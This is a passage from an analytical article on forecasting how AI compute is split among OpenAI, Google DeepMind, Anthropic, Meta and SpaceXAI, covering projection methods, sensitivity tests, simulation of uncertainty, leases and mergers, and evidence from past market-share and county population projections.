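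If a developer's odds grow 10 percent faster each year than the analyst assumed, Δr is about 0.095. After five years, shares projected at 10, 50 and 90 percent would instead be about 15, 62 and 93.5 percent. The approximation gives gains of 4, 12 and 4 points, which is close enough for a quick check. It fails for large errors, and at the bottom of Anthropic's interval it gives a 2030 share of 101 percent, where the exact answer is 89.

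### Anthropic's two starting figures

The next table repeats the projection for 2030 with three values of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024. The share-of-growth method assumes that the group's total compute triples every year.

| Method | 145,000 H100e | 209,000 H100e | 298,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-share | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Share-of-growth | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Shift-share | 65% | 45% | 21% |
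| Separate-growth | 89% | 56% | 18% |
| Log-odds | 91% | 61% | 21% |

All five methods nearly agree in the right-hand column. If Anthropic had 298,000 H100e at the end of 2024, its share of the group was already 19.2 percent and hardly changed during 2025, which leaves almost no trend to extend. So the methods disagree in the central projection largely because of a trend that may not have existed.

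The first two methods barely react, because constant-share ignores the base year and share-of-growth depends mostly on the chips added in 2025.

Errors in the 2025 figure matter even more. Epoch AI's interval for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is 842,000 to 1,717,000 H100e, proportionally almost as wide as its 2024 interval. Across that range, Anthropic's projected share in 2030 runs from 14 to 92 percent under separate growth and from 16 to 84 percent under shift-share. Even under constant-share, it runs from 15 to 26 percent. An analyst who has time to improve only one of the ten numbers should therefore probably choose Anthropic's 2025 compute, which comes from a competitor's memo.

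### Two estimates of OpenAI's compute in 2024

OpenAI's power capacity implies that it had 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, while its spending implies 506,000. The table shows the five developers' projected 2030 shares using each estimate.

| Developer | Shift-share, power | Shift-share, spending | Separate-growth, power | Separate-growth, spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 39% | 11% | 26% | 8% |
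| Google DeepMind | 12% | 23% | 9% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 45% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 13% | 19% | 8% | 10% |
| SpaceXAI | −9% | −4% | 1% | 2% |

DeepMind's projected share nearly doubles under shift-share, although nothing about DeepMind has changed. A higher figure for OpenAI lowers every other developer's share in 2024, which makes their later shares look like improvements. DeepMind's projection therefore depends on how well the analyst measured OpenAI.

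The power estimate is the better of the two, but it is sensitive to rounding. OpenAI published its capacity to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so its 2024 figure of 0.6 GW could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65 GW. Under separate growth, that rounding alone means OpenAI's projected 2030 share could range from 19 to 35 percent.

Anthropic's figure for 2024 is also estimated from spending. If spending overstated Anthropic's compute by 31 percent, as it apparently did for OpenAI, Anthropic had only about 159,000 H100e. Its share in 2030 would then be 83 percent under separate growth and 60 percent under shift-share. There is no strong reason to expect the same bias in both companies, since they rented different chips at different prices, but it is one way the central projection could be wrong.

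### Starting from 2023

Measuring growth over two years instead of one should help, because an error in the base year then has half as much effect on the annual rate. OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024, from the 103,000 H100e that Epoch AI gives for the end of 2023, and 4.5-fold in 2025, an average of 4.1-fold a year. Using 4.1 instead of 4.5 lowers its projected compute in 2030 by 37 percent. Its share falls from 26 to 18 percent if the other four developers keep their 2025 growth rates. That comparison is unfair to OpenAI, since the others might also have grown more slowly in 2024.

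A rough figure for Anthropic makes a fairer comparison possible. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI. A smooth exponential curve through that total and the $2.5 billion Anthropic spent in 2024 implies a rate of about $0.92 billion a year when 2023 ended. H100s rented for around $3 an hour in 2023 and Anthropic probably paid less, so $2.50 is a reasonable guess:

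$0.92 billion ÷ ($2.50 × 8,760) ≈ 42,000 H100e

The next table uses this figure to project Anthropic's share of its and OpenAI's combined compute. The range in the last column comes from lowering Anthropic's base-year compute by 31 percent and raising it by 43 percent, the same proportions as in Epoch AI's interval for 2024.

| Base year | Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's in that year | Yearly growth of the ratio | Anthropic's share of the pair in 2030 | Range |
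|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.54 | 1.26× | 69% | 27–93% |
| 2023 | 0.41 | 1.30× | 71% | 51–86% |

The central projection barely changes, which is mild evidence that 2025 was not an unusual year for these two companies. The range is much narrower because Anthropic's 2024 compute no longer enters the projection and the error in the 2023 figure is raised to the power of 2.5 instead of 5.

Older data are often worse, though, and that can cancel the benefit. OpenAI's 0.2 GW for 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, a factor of 1.67 between the ends, compared with 1.18 for the 2024 figure. In a projection to 2030 these factors become

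- 1.67^2.5 = 3.6 with 2023 as the base year
- 1.18⁵ = 2.3 with 2024 as the base year

Rounding causes more error in the projection of OpenAI's compute when the base period is longer. Doubling the base period reduces the error only if the older starting figure's proportional error, measured in logarithms, is less than about twice the newer one's.

The base year matters more when the two companies are compared by spending. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's spending on compute grew 2.7-fold and OpenAI's grew 2.4-fold. If those rates continue, Anthropic's share of the pair's spending rises from 29 percent in 2025 to 44 percent in 2030, and OpenAI stays ahead. Josh You finds faster longer-run growth, at fourfold a year for Anthropic (in data from 2023 to the third quarter of 2026) and threefold a year for OpenAI. At those rates, Anthropic's share reaches 64 percent in 2030.

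Revenue projections also depend on the start date chosen for the trend. In a newsletter post published before Anthropic overtook OpenAI, Epoch AI measured each company's growth from the date its annualised revenue reached $1 billion. On that measure, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, and Epoch AI projected that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. But since July 2025, Anthropic's revenue had grown at only sevenfold a year. If OpenAI's growth rate stayed the same, Anthropic would take about 50% longer to close any given gap at the sevenfold rate than at the tenfold rate.

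### One-off events that turn into trends

Adding the Colossus 1 contract to the end-2025 figures moves 4.6 percentage points from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. With that change, the shift-share method projects a 2030 share of 73 percent for Anthropic, instead of 45, and minus 36 percent for SpaceXAI. The contract adds 27 points to Anthropic's share because the method counts the launch share six times. In effect, the projection has Anthropic renting another Colossus 1, scaled up to match the industry's growth, in each of the next five years.

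There are two other ways to treat the contract:

- The analyst can keep the trend from before the deal and add 4.6 points once, which gives Anthropic 50 percent. This assumes that the deal permanently raised Anthropic's position relative to its rivals.
- The analyst can add only the 280,000 H100e themselves. If the group's total triples every year, they will be 0.02 percent of it in 2030, so Anthropic's share stays at 45 percent.

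The last option is right if the contract replaced chips that Anthropic would soon have rented from someone else. Adding the points once makes more sense if the extra compute helped Anthropic win customers and it used their payments to buy more compute. Treating the deal as a yearly event is hard to defend because SpaceX has a limited number of data centres to rent out.

An event that just misses the launch date can also distort the trend. A second cluster of 110,000 Nvidia chips, with about 278,000 H100e of compute, was running at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre by April 2026. Epoch AI thinks there was a one-in-three chance that any of it was already running on 31 December 2025. If all of it had been, SpaceXAI's share at the end of 2025 would have been 13.9 percent, almost the same as a year earlier, and the shift-share method would give it 14 percent in 2030 instead of minus 9 percent.

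Large clusters arrive all at once, so this will keep happening with year-end data. One remedy is to average each developer's compute over the two or three quarters around the launch date, where quarterly estimates exist. Another is to run the projection with and without the next large cluster.

The world total reflects a one-off event of its own, the surge in chip sales in 2023. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that new sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2023 surge probably explains much of the difference.

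A surge in the world's total compute lowers a developer's share of it, while a surge in the developer's own chips raises that share. Suppose OpenAI starts from 10.9 percent at the end of 2025 and its compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year. If the world's total grows 3.3-fold a year, OpenAI passes a quarter of it in October 2029. If the total grows 2.5-fold, OpenAI passes a quarter in late summer 2027. Epoch AI cites the 2023 jump in Nvidia's sales as one reason there is not yet enough evidence for stable trendlines.

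### Revised data

A correction to the data can change the trend even when it seems to change only the level. Epoch AI wrote when it launched its data on chip ownership that five hyperscalers controlled about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. Its later figures show a rise from 63 to 71 percent. The difference is probably due to the duplicate Oracle chips that Epoch AI removed in April 2026. They made up about 5 percent of the total, and dividing the old shares by 0.95 gives 63 and 70 percent.

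The revision raised the latest share by about 4 points. If both versions cover the seven quarters to the end of 2025, a straight-line projection puts the hyperscalers' share at the end of 2030 at 86 percent with the old data and 94 percent with the new. That difference of 8 points is twice the change in the latest share. It would have been nearly 17 points if the revision had not also raised the share for 2024.

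Mixing two versions of a dataset does much more harm than using an old one. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36 percent, because it concluded that Google had moved to newer generations faster than it had thought. Suppose for simplicity that the revision was equally large for 2024 and 2025, and that DeepMind's fraction of Google's chips stays the same. The shift-share method then gives these shares for DeepMind in 2030:

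| TPU data used | DeepMind's share in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Old estimates for both years | 7% |
| New estimates for both years | 12% |
| Old estimate for 2024, new estimate for 2025 | 31% |

In the last row, DeepMind's share is close to OpenAI's 32 percent because the spreadsheet combines data downloaded on two different dates. If both years use the new estimates, OpenAI's share is more than three times DeepMind's. An analyst can prevent this error by saving the whole dataset with its download date and downloading the data for every year again whenever any year's data change.

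People also choose base years according to what data is available. Epoch AI starts its series on the hyperscalers in 2024 because it has tracked TPUs only since 2023, and the totals were unstable with less than a year of past data. That is a sensible reason, but 2024 may not have been a typical year to start from.

### A step-by-step test

The test takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet.

1. Choose a baseline: one target year, one method and the best estimate of every input.
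2. Change the base year to every other year with usable data. Where there is only one, move each developer's base-year figure to the ends of its interval.
3. Change the launch year, or move the launch-year figures in the same way.
4. Switch to each of the other methods.
5. Change the trend, by letting growth differences fade or by taking out one-off events.
6. Put the results in a table, then repeat it for earlier target years to find the horizon at which they differ by more than the question can bear.

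For Anthropic's share in 2030, with separate growth from 2024 to 2025 as the baseline, the table looks like this:

| What changes | Anthropic's share in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| Anthropic's end-2024 compute, low or high | 89% or 18% |
| Anthropic's end-2025 compute, low or high | 14% or 92% |
| OpenAI's end-2024 compute, from spending | 69% |
| SpaceXAI's second Colossus 2 cluster counted in 2025 | 50% |
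| Colossus 1 contract included in the trend | 82% |
| Method: constant-share, share-of-growth or shift-share | 19%, 21% or 45% |
| Growth differences fade by a fifth or by half each year | 38% or 25% |

The result is most sensitive to Anthropic's two compute figures, more than to the choice of method. Changing one input at a time leaves out combinations, such as a low figure for 2024 and a high one for 2025. Estimating how likely those combinations are requires simulating all the errors jointly.

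Step 3 is worth doing even though the latest data seems the obvious starting point, because moving that point by one quarter can change the result substantially. For example, Anthropic's share of its and OpenAI's combined revenue can be projected by extending the last quarter's change in log-odds. A projection from the second quarter of 2026 gives Anthropic 98 percent in the third quarter of 2027, while one starting a quarter later gives 61 percent.

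A 20-point gap between projected shares is acceptable for judging whether Anthropic will still be a large buyer of chips in 2028, but even five points may be too many for judging whether it will have more compute than OpenAI. The next table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest projected shares at the end of each year. The two middle columns compare the constant-share, share-of-growth, shift-share and separate-growth methods. The last column uses only the separate-growth method and moves Anthropic's end-2024 compute from one end of its interval to the other.

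| Year | OpenAI, four methods | Anthropic, four methods | Anthropic, end-2024 compute low or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 2027 | 4 | 13 | 31 |
| 2028 | 6 | 21 | 48 |
| 2029 | 9 | 29 | 62 |
| 2030 | 13 | 36 | 71 |

If the limit is 10 points, the methods agree well enough about Anthropic until some time in 2027 and about OpenAI until 2029. But uncertainty about a single base-year figure moves Anthropic's projection by more than 10 points before the end of 2026. The small gaps between methods for OpenAI are also misleading, because all four methods use the same 386,000 H100e for 2024 and would share any error in it. Replacing that figure with the spending estimate moves the shift-share projection for 2030 by 28 points.

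An analyst with several base years can average the projections instead of choosing one, which usually made Rayer's county projections slightly more accurate. Averaging the log-ratio projections from 2023 and 2024 gives Anthropic 70 percent of the pair's compute in 2030. Varying Anthropic's 2024 compute across its whole interval moves that share between 49 and 85 percent, compared with between 27 and 93 percent without averaging.

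Averaging over several base periods reduces the effect of launch-year errors less than that of base-year errors, because every base period ends in the launch year. In a five-year shift-share projection that averages a one-year and a two-year base period, an error in the launch share is multiplied by 4.75, compared with 6 for the one-year period alone. Data for the end of 2026 would help more. With 2024 as the base year and 2026 as the launch year, a projection for 2030 would multiply an error in the 2026 share by 3 and an error in the 2024 share by 2.

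## Putting a range on the projection

A simulation shows how likely each projected share is. It varies all the inputs together and chooses likely values more often than unlikely ones.

### How a simulation of shares works

Each run of the simulation, called a draw, is one possible history. For the five developers it goes like this:

1. Pick each developer's compute at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 at random from its range of plausible values.
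2. Calculate growth rates from those amounts, and pick how much of the difference between developers carries on.
3. For every later year, add a random number to the logarithm of each developer's compute. The log-ratios between developers then wander from year to year instead of following a straight line.
4. Decide at random whether any one-off event happens, such as a large lease.
5. Add up the five amounts in the target year and divide each by that sum.

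After 10,000 draws, the analyst sorts each developer's shares from lowest to highest. The 500th share from each end marks a limit of the central 90 percent range, and the middle share is the median. The fraction of draws in which a developer has the largest share is its probability of leading.

Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals can supply step 1. If the errors are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

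σ = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.29

because 90 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. This gives 0.17 for OpenAI at the end of 2025, 0.28 for DeepMind, 0.22 for Anthropic, 0.30 for Meta and 0.07 for SpaceXAI.

The division in step 5 has to happen within each draw, which gives OpenAI a share of about 21 to 36 percent. Dividing the low end of OpenAI's interval by the sum of all five low ends, and the high end by the sum of all five high ends, produces a "low" share of 29 percent that is above the "high" share of 25 percent. Pairing OpenAI's low end with the other four developers' high ends, and the reverse, gives 16 to 42 percent. That range is too wide because it requires all five estimates to be badly wrong at once, with OpenAI's wrong in one direction and the other four wrong in the opposite direction.

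### Which errors cancel

If Epoch AI had overestimated all five developers' compute by 10 percent, every share would still be correct. An error that affects only some developers partly cancels. If slow chip installation cut both DeepMind's and Meta's compute by 20 percent, DeepMind's share of the group would fall from 25.8 to 22.6 percent. If the same error affected DeepMind alone, its share would fall to 21.8 percent.

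An error in estimating how a company splits its chips between AI development and other uses mostly isn't offset by an opposite error in another developer's estimate. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind used between 32 and 67 percent of Google's operating AI chips. The rest serve search, advertising and cloud customers. The uncertainty in this split accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variance in the logarithm of DeepMind's compute. With everything else held at its median, it moves DeepMind's share of compute among developers between 19 and 34 percent.

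A simulation that draws every developer separately therefore gets some of this wrong. Epoch AI links some inputs within a single developer's estimate, such as DeepMind's shares of Google's cloud and internal compute, which it gives a correlation of 0.5. Its published intervals include no links between developers, but it publishes its code, so an analyst could pick one installation delay per draw and apply it to every developer it affects.

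### Who had the most compute in 2025

With two developers there is no need to simulate. By Epoch AI's medians, OpenAI had 1.743 million H100e at the end of 2025 and DeepMind had 1.583 million, a difference of 0.096 in logarithms. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of that difference is √(0.17² + 0.28²) = 0.33. The probability that DeepMind really had more is

Φ(−0.096 ÷ 0.33) = Φ(−0.29) ≈ 38 percent

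OpenAI's lead of 10 percent is therefore not much better than a guess.

The 38 percent figure is rough. OpenAI's interval extends further below its median than above it, partly because the company's disclosed gigawatts may include cooling. Centring both lognormals on the middle of the intervals instead of the medians raises the probability to 46 percent. Giving the two errors a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 35 percent.

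The same calculation gives Anthropic an 8 percent chance of having had more compute than OpenAI, which is probably too high. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind, partly because OpenAI raised about 50 percent more money in 2025. The intervals don't reflect direct comparisons like that.

### How quickly the leader becomes uncertain

Step 3 needs a size for the yearly random changes. The five developers' growth factors in 2025 ranged from 3.0 to 5.7, and the standard deviation of their logarithms was 0.23. A developer one standard deviation above the average would have a growth factor 26 percent higher than the average.

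Even this much variation may not have been real. If Epoch AI's errors for 2024 and 2025 were independent, they would produce a spread of about 0.36 among developers that had all grown at the same rate. The observed spread is smaller, so measurement error could account for all of it. The true spread could also be larger, since one year of data is weak evidence of how much growth varies over time.

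The next table uses 0.23 anyway. It gives the probability that each developer has the most compute of the five, assuming all five have the same expected growth after 2025.

| Developer | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 57% | 45% | 39% |
| Google DeepMind | 36% | 35% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| SpaceXAI | under 1% | under 1% | 1% |

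OpenAI's chance of leading falls to 50 percent or less within two years. The 90 percent range for its share widens from 21–36 percent at the end of 2025 to roughly 11–50 percent in 2030.

These figures leave out the trend, which matters more for Anthropic than the random changes do. The following table covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, and varies how much of the 2025 difference in their growth carries over from each year to the next. That difference is based on each draw's own compute amounts for 2024 and 2025, so a draw that overestimates Anthropic's 2025 compute also overestimates its growth.

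| Survives each year | Anthropic's median share of the pair in 2030 | 90% range | Probability that Anthropic has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 16–71% | 31% |
| Half | 46% | 15–80% | 43% |
| 80 percent | 56% | 10–93% | 57% |
| All | 69% | 5–99% | 63% |

If an analyst has no reason to prefer any of these rows and weights them equally, Anthropic has a 49 percent chance of having more compute than OpenAI in 2030. Even in the last row, where the median is 69 percent, the probability is only 63 percent. Treating the 2025 growth difference as known exactly would raise that to 84 percent. Leaving measurement error out of the trend is probably the easiest way to get a range that is much too narrow.

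### How much shares change in other industries

The data on AI developers cover too short a period to show how much shares usually change, so it makes sense to look at industries with longer records. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, followed the leading firms in 45 narrow Japanese manufacturing industries, such as beer, margarine and cash registers, for up to 25 years from 1974.

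Economists had long disagreed about whether market leaders tend to keep or lose their position. Sutton objected that nobody had said how long a leader should last if neither view were true. He used a random walk as the benchmark, in which a narrowing of the leader's margin makes neither further narrowing nor recovery more likely. Leads last surprisingly long even under this assumption, so a long-lived leader isn't evidence of special ability.

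He then counted how often the second-ranked firm overtook the leader, starting from the fifth year of data.

| Years later | Industries where it had happened | Random walk predicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.2–6.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7–11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1–16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4–18.9 |

The random walk does well for five years and then predicts somewhat too many changes of leader. The count stays within the interval here but fell outside it for two of the four starting dates Sutton tried. A separate test on 18 industries found 5 late overtakings where the benchmark predicted 9. Sutton (2007), the journal version, concludes that at least some industries favour the leader more than chance would.

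Sutton also found that the typical yearly change in a share, in percentage points, grows with the square root of the share. If one firm has four times the share of another, its share typically changes by about twice as many points, which is half as much relative to its size. A simulation can copy this by giving smaller developers more variable growth. If the standard deviation of Anthropic's growth is 0.23, OpenAI's would be 0.19 and SpaceXAI's 0.32.

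This rule may not fit AI compute well. Sutton attributes it to large firms selling more products, whose separate successes and failures partly average out. A large AI developer may have larger contracts rather than more of them, in which case much less averages out.

Shares also seem to move faster in AI. Suppose OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 were known exactly and equal to the medians, so that OpenAI had 46 percent more. With yearly changes of 0.23 and no trend, Anthropic would have more than a 40 percent chance of being ahead at the end of at least one of the next five years. In Sutton's data, the second firm did so in 20 percent of industries. The comparison is loose because the leaders in his data started with different margins. Still, halving the yearly changes would be hard to justify for companies whose compute quadruples in a year. The random walk itself seems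 to apply to AI too, as a default for projecting a few years ahead when there is no good evidence for a trend.

Sutton's case studies give reason not to expect a precise number for any industry. Margarine makers constantly launched new varieties, but their shares barely moved because rivals copied every success. In beer, years of competition over packaging changed little, and then one new product moved the fourth-largest brewer to second place. He could not find measurable features that would have predicted which pattern an industry would follow.

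He chose Japan partly because mergers there were rare. His whole dataset has only one merger involving leading firms, and no case of a new entrant overtaking a leader. Anyone who bases a projection's yearly changes on his results has to add mergers and entry separately.

### Leases

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced in May 2026 that the company would get all of Colossus 1 within the month. The contract moves 4.6 percentage points of share from SpaceXAI to Anthropic.

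For Anthropic, this is about as large as one ordinary year's change in the simulation. For SpaceXAI, it means losing 46 percent of its compute, which yearly changes of 0.23 would produce about once in 200 years. If the changes are random and independent, there is also no reason for Anthropic to gain exactly what SpaceXAI loses.

Nobody's compute data showed the causes of the deal. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking the site to its other data centres because of delays and mismatched chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and was growing at an annual rate of 80-fold in early 2026. Three months before the deal, Elon Musk had been calling Anthropic "evil".

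The arrangement has since grown. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), by June it covered about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, and as of October the fee was due to rise to about $3.1 billion a month in December. At the June price per GPU, the December fee would pay for about 800,000 GPUs. Either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027, so all of this compute could change hands again by the end of May.

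### Mergers and reallocation

To account for a possible merger, the analyst can project the two developers separately and add their shares in the draws where the merger happens. The effect on the ranking can be large. If Anthropic and SpaceXAI had been one company at the end of 2025, it would have had 29.5 percent of the group's compute, slightly more than OpenAI. The analyst should state in advance which name inherits the combined share, or nobody will be able to score the forecast. On a smaller scale, SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor in 2026, and Epoch AI expects to count Cursor's compute with SpaceXAI's from now on.

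Google and Meta can change their labs' shares of compute by reallocating chips they already own, without a new purchase or contract, and outsiders might not find out for months. If Google had given DeepMind another tenth of its operating AI chips at the end of 2025, about 340,000 H100e, DeepMind's share of the group's compute would have been 29.8 percent instead of 25.8 percent. OpenAI's share would have fallen from 28.4 to 26.9 percent, putting DeepMind first.

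SpaceX, by contrast, seems to be moving chips away from its own AI lab. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that renting out compute brings in more than half of the company's revenue and that Musk is sidelining some of its own AI projects. How many chips SpaceX gives its lab depends on rental prices and on how well SpaceXAI's models sell, so the lab's past compute is a poor predictor of its future share. A simulation can treat the fraction of chips that a parent company gives its lab as a separate quantity that changes every year.

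### New developers

The log-ratio method cannot project a developer that doesn't exist yet, because its share is zero. It also cannot project a new company until that company discloses some compute. Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and three other well-known AI researchers launched in August 2026, has published no capacity figures, according to FutureSearch.

The simplest remedy is to add a sixth category, "others", for all remaining AI developers. This category already has some compute, so the method works for it, and it can include newcomers as they grow. The analyst should exclude cloud customers and recommendation systems, which would otherwise make "others" larger than the five developers combined.

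The "others" category allows for entry in general but will not produce a single large new rival. For that, the analyst needs an explicit probability. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a newcomer takes a tenth of the group's compute. Over five years the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 percent

and in those draws every existing developer's share is multiplied by 0.9.

There is little evidence for the 5 percent. xAI was founded in 2023 and had 14 percent of the five developers' compute by the end of 2024, so fast entry is possible, but it has probably become more expensive. FutureSearch's median forecast for the start-up Ineffable Intelligence is 0.11 GW at the end of 2028, less than a hundredth of what Anthropic plans to have by then.

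### Export rules

Some forecasts depend on a rule that governments could change. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. A fall from 4 to 1 percent in two years would mean that Huawei's output halves relative to Nvidia's each year.

An average of this forecast and one in which Huawei does get the memory would describe neither case. It is better to pick the rule first in each draw and then use the growth rate that goes with it. The rule matters a lot for Chinese developers' share of world compute, but it has little direct effect on the split among the five American developers, who don't depend on Huawei.

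### Probabilities or scenarios

Anthropic could end or expand its SpaceX lease. In November 2026 there were reports that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to have the compute back but he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). He later said Anthropic could seek another 10 GW, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports. Musk is selling the capacity, so his prediction deserves some skepticism.

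An analyst can turn these possibilities into named scenarios for the end of 2027, using the companies' planned power capacity:

- **Plans hold.** OpenAI has 12 GW and Anthropic has 9.5, so Anthropic has 44 percent of the pair's total.
- **SpaceX takes its chips back.** If Anthropic loses 2 GW (a guess, because neither company has published the power involved) and doesn't replace it in time, its share is 38 percent.
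- **Anthropic gets another 10 GW.** Its share is 62 percent.

Scenarios like these are easy to understand and need no probabilities, but readers tend to treat them as equally likely or to assume that nothing outside them can happen. Adding 10 GW for one customer by the end of 2027 would take all the new capacity that SpaceX hopes to build that year.

To include the scenarios in the simulation, the analyst has to assign each one a probability. Suppose there is a 65 percent chance that the plans hold, a 25 percent chance that the lease is lost and a 10 percent chance of the extra 10 GW. Anthropic's average share stays at about 44 percent, because the two events roughly offset each other. If the simulation's uncertainty about measurement and growth also applies to the plans, the 90 percent range is 25 to 66 percent without the two events and 24 to 69 percent with them.

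Such dramatic events add little to the range because two years of ordinary uncertainty already cover most of their possible effects. They matter more over short horizons. In a forecast for June 2027 made from good data for March, the chance that SpaceX or Anthropic ends the lease could easily be the largest source of uncertainty.

A rough probability is defensible for the lease, because it has published exit dates and both companies' incentives are fairly clear. For a merger between two of the five, or a war that stops chip production in Taiwan, a probability may add little except false precision. The analyst can instead show these events as scenarios beside the range and state that the range assumes they don't happen.

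## How share projections have compared with outcomes

Demographers have checked projections of population shares for thousands of counties against later censuses, and marketing researchers have checked projections of market shares for brands of crackers and toilet tissue. Few forecasts of AI developers' shares have reached the dates they were made for. The most detailed of these, the compute forecast published with AI 2027, was close on the world's total compute and the leading developer's compute for 2025, but its figure for the compute xAI would add was about three times the actual amount.

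### A century of county projections

Rayer tested population projections for 2,482 US counties between 1900 and 2000. He projected each county's population using only earlier censuses, then compared the projection with the later count. He used the three ratio methods (constant-share, share-of-growth and shift-share) and linear and exponential extrapolation.

The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the later count. It covers target years from 1960 to 2000 and uses a 20-year base period.

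| Method | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.8% | 19.4% | 30.6% |
| Share-of-growth | 10.2% | 20.6% | 33.3% |
| Shift-share | 12.4% | 27.4% | 45.7% |
| Exponential | 10.1% | 22.7% | 57.7% |
| Constant-share | 13.6% | 27.4% | 42.9% |
| Average of all five | 9.5% | 19.4% | 34.7% |

For most methods, the error grew by a similar amount each decade. Exponential extrapolation was nearly the best single method over 10 years but the worst over 30, because it compounded the growth of a few counties that had boomed in the base period.

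These errors are in projected population, not projected share. Rayer also extrapolated the national total from past data, so an inaccurate total adds to the error of the three ratio methods. Constant-share and shift-share used the same total, so comparing them is fair.

The errors depended heavily on how fast a county had been growing. The next table covers 20-year projections for target years from 1940 to 2000. The number in brackets is the average signed error, so a minus means the projections were too low on average.

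| Past growth per decade | Linear | Shift-share | Exponential | Constant-share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −15% | 49 (−49) | 86 (−86) | 29 (−27) | 46 (+41) |
| −15% to −5% | 18 (−14) | 41 (−40) | 16 (−9) | 39 (+37) |
| −5% to 5% | 14 (−2) | 19 (−13) | 14 (−2) | 27 (+24) |
| 5% to 15% | 17 (+2) | 17 (+1) | 18 (+5) | 21 (+11) |
| 15% to 30% | 21 (+4) | 24 (+11) | 27 (+16) | 21 (0) |
| Above 30% | 31 (+5) | 39 (+21) | 108 (+99) | 29 (−14) |

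For the fastest-declining counties, shift-share projected on average only 14% of the residents that the census later counted. For the fastest-growing counties, exponential extrapolation projected about twice as many people as the census counted. Both errors occurred because extreme growth and decline tend to move back towards the average, so a method that extends them unchanged exaggerates them.

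They don't move all the way back, though. Constant-share was 14 percent too low for the fastest-growing counties, so those counties went on gaining share, only more slowly than before. The two columns can be combined to estimate how much of the trend lasted. A mixture of two projections has the same mixture of their average errors, and

0.4 × 21.1 − 0.6 × 14.2 ≈ 0

so carrying forward about 40 percent of the past change in share would have removed the average error for this group. For the fastest-declining counties the figure is about a third, which is also what Miller found best for counties in his work on employment. The fraction varies, however. For counties that had grown by 15 to 30 percent a decade, carrying forward none of the change was about right.

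### Base periods and launch years

Once the base period reached ten years, lengthening it made little difference except for exponential extrapolation. Projecting 20 years ahead, linear extrapolation missed by 20.7 percent with a 10-year base period, 19.4 percent with 20 years and 19.8 percent with 30. Projecting 30 years ahead, exponential extrapolation had an average error of 4,489 percent with a 10-year base period and 58 percent with a 20-year one. In an earlier test on US states by Smith and Sincich, base periods shorter than ten years produced larger errors, especially over long horizons.

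The launch year largely determined whether projections came out too high or too low. Ten-year county projections launched from 1970 and 1990 were too low on average, and those launched from 1980 were too high. Rayer explains in his 2004 paper that the typical county grew faster in the 1970s than in any other decade of the century. Nobody could have known this in advance, and anyone extending earlier growth to 1980 was bound to project too low.

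This kind of error distorts shares less, because it cancels out to the extent that it affects every county or AI developer equally.

### Averaging several methods

For projections twenty years ahead, the average of all five methods had an error of 19.4 percent, the same as linear extrapolation, the best single method. Averaging was still useful, because an analyst in 1960 did not know that linear extrapolation would turn out best and could get the same accuracy without choosing a method. Averaging over 10-, 20- and 30-year base periods reduced the error of linear extrapolation slightly, to 18.8 percent.

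A plain average fails when one of the methods produces an absurd result. With a 10-year base period and a 30-year horizon, the average of the five methods missed by 921 percent because it included the exponential projections. Dropping the highest and lowest projection for each county before averaging reduced the error to 33 percent.

Rayer also tried choosing the method by each county's past growth, using exponential extrapolation for declining counties, linear for slow-growing ones and constant-share for fast-growing ones. This lowered the error further, to 18.2 percent over 20 years. But he picked the rule after seeing which method had worked for which group in the same data, so it would probably be less accurate on new data.

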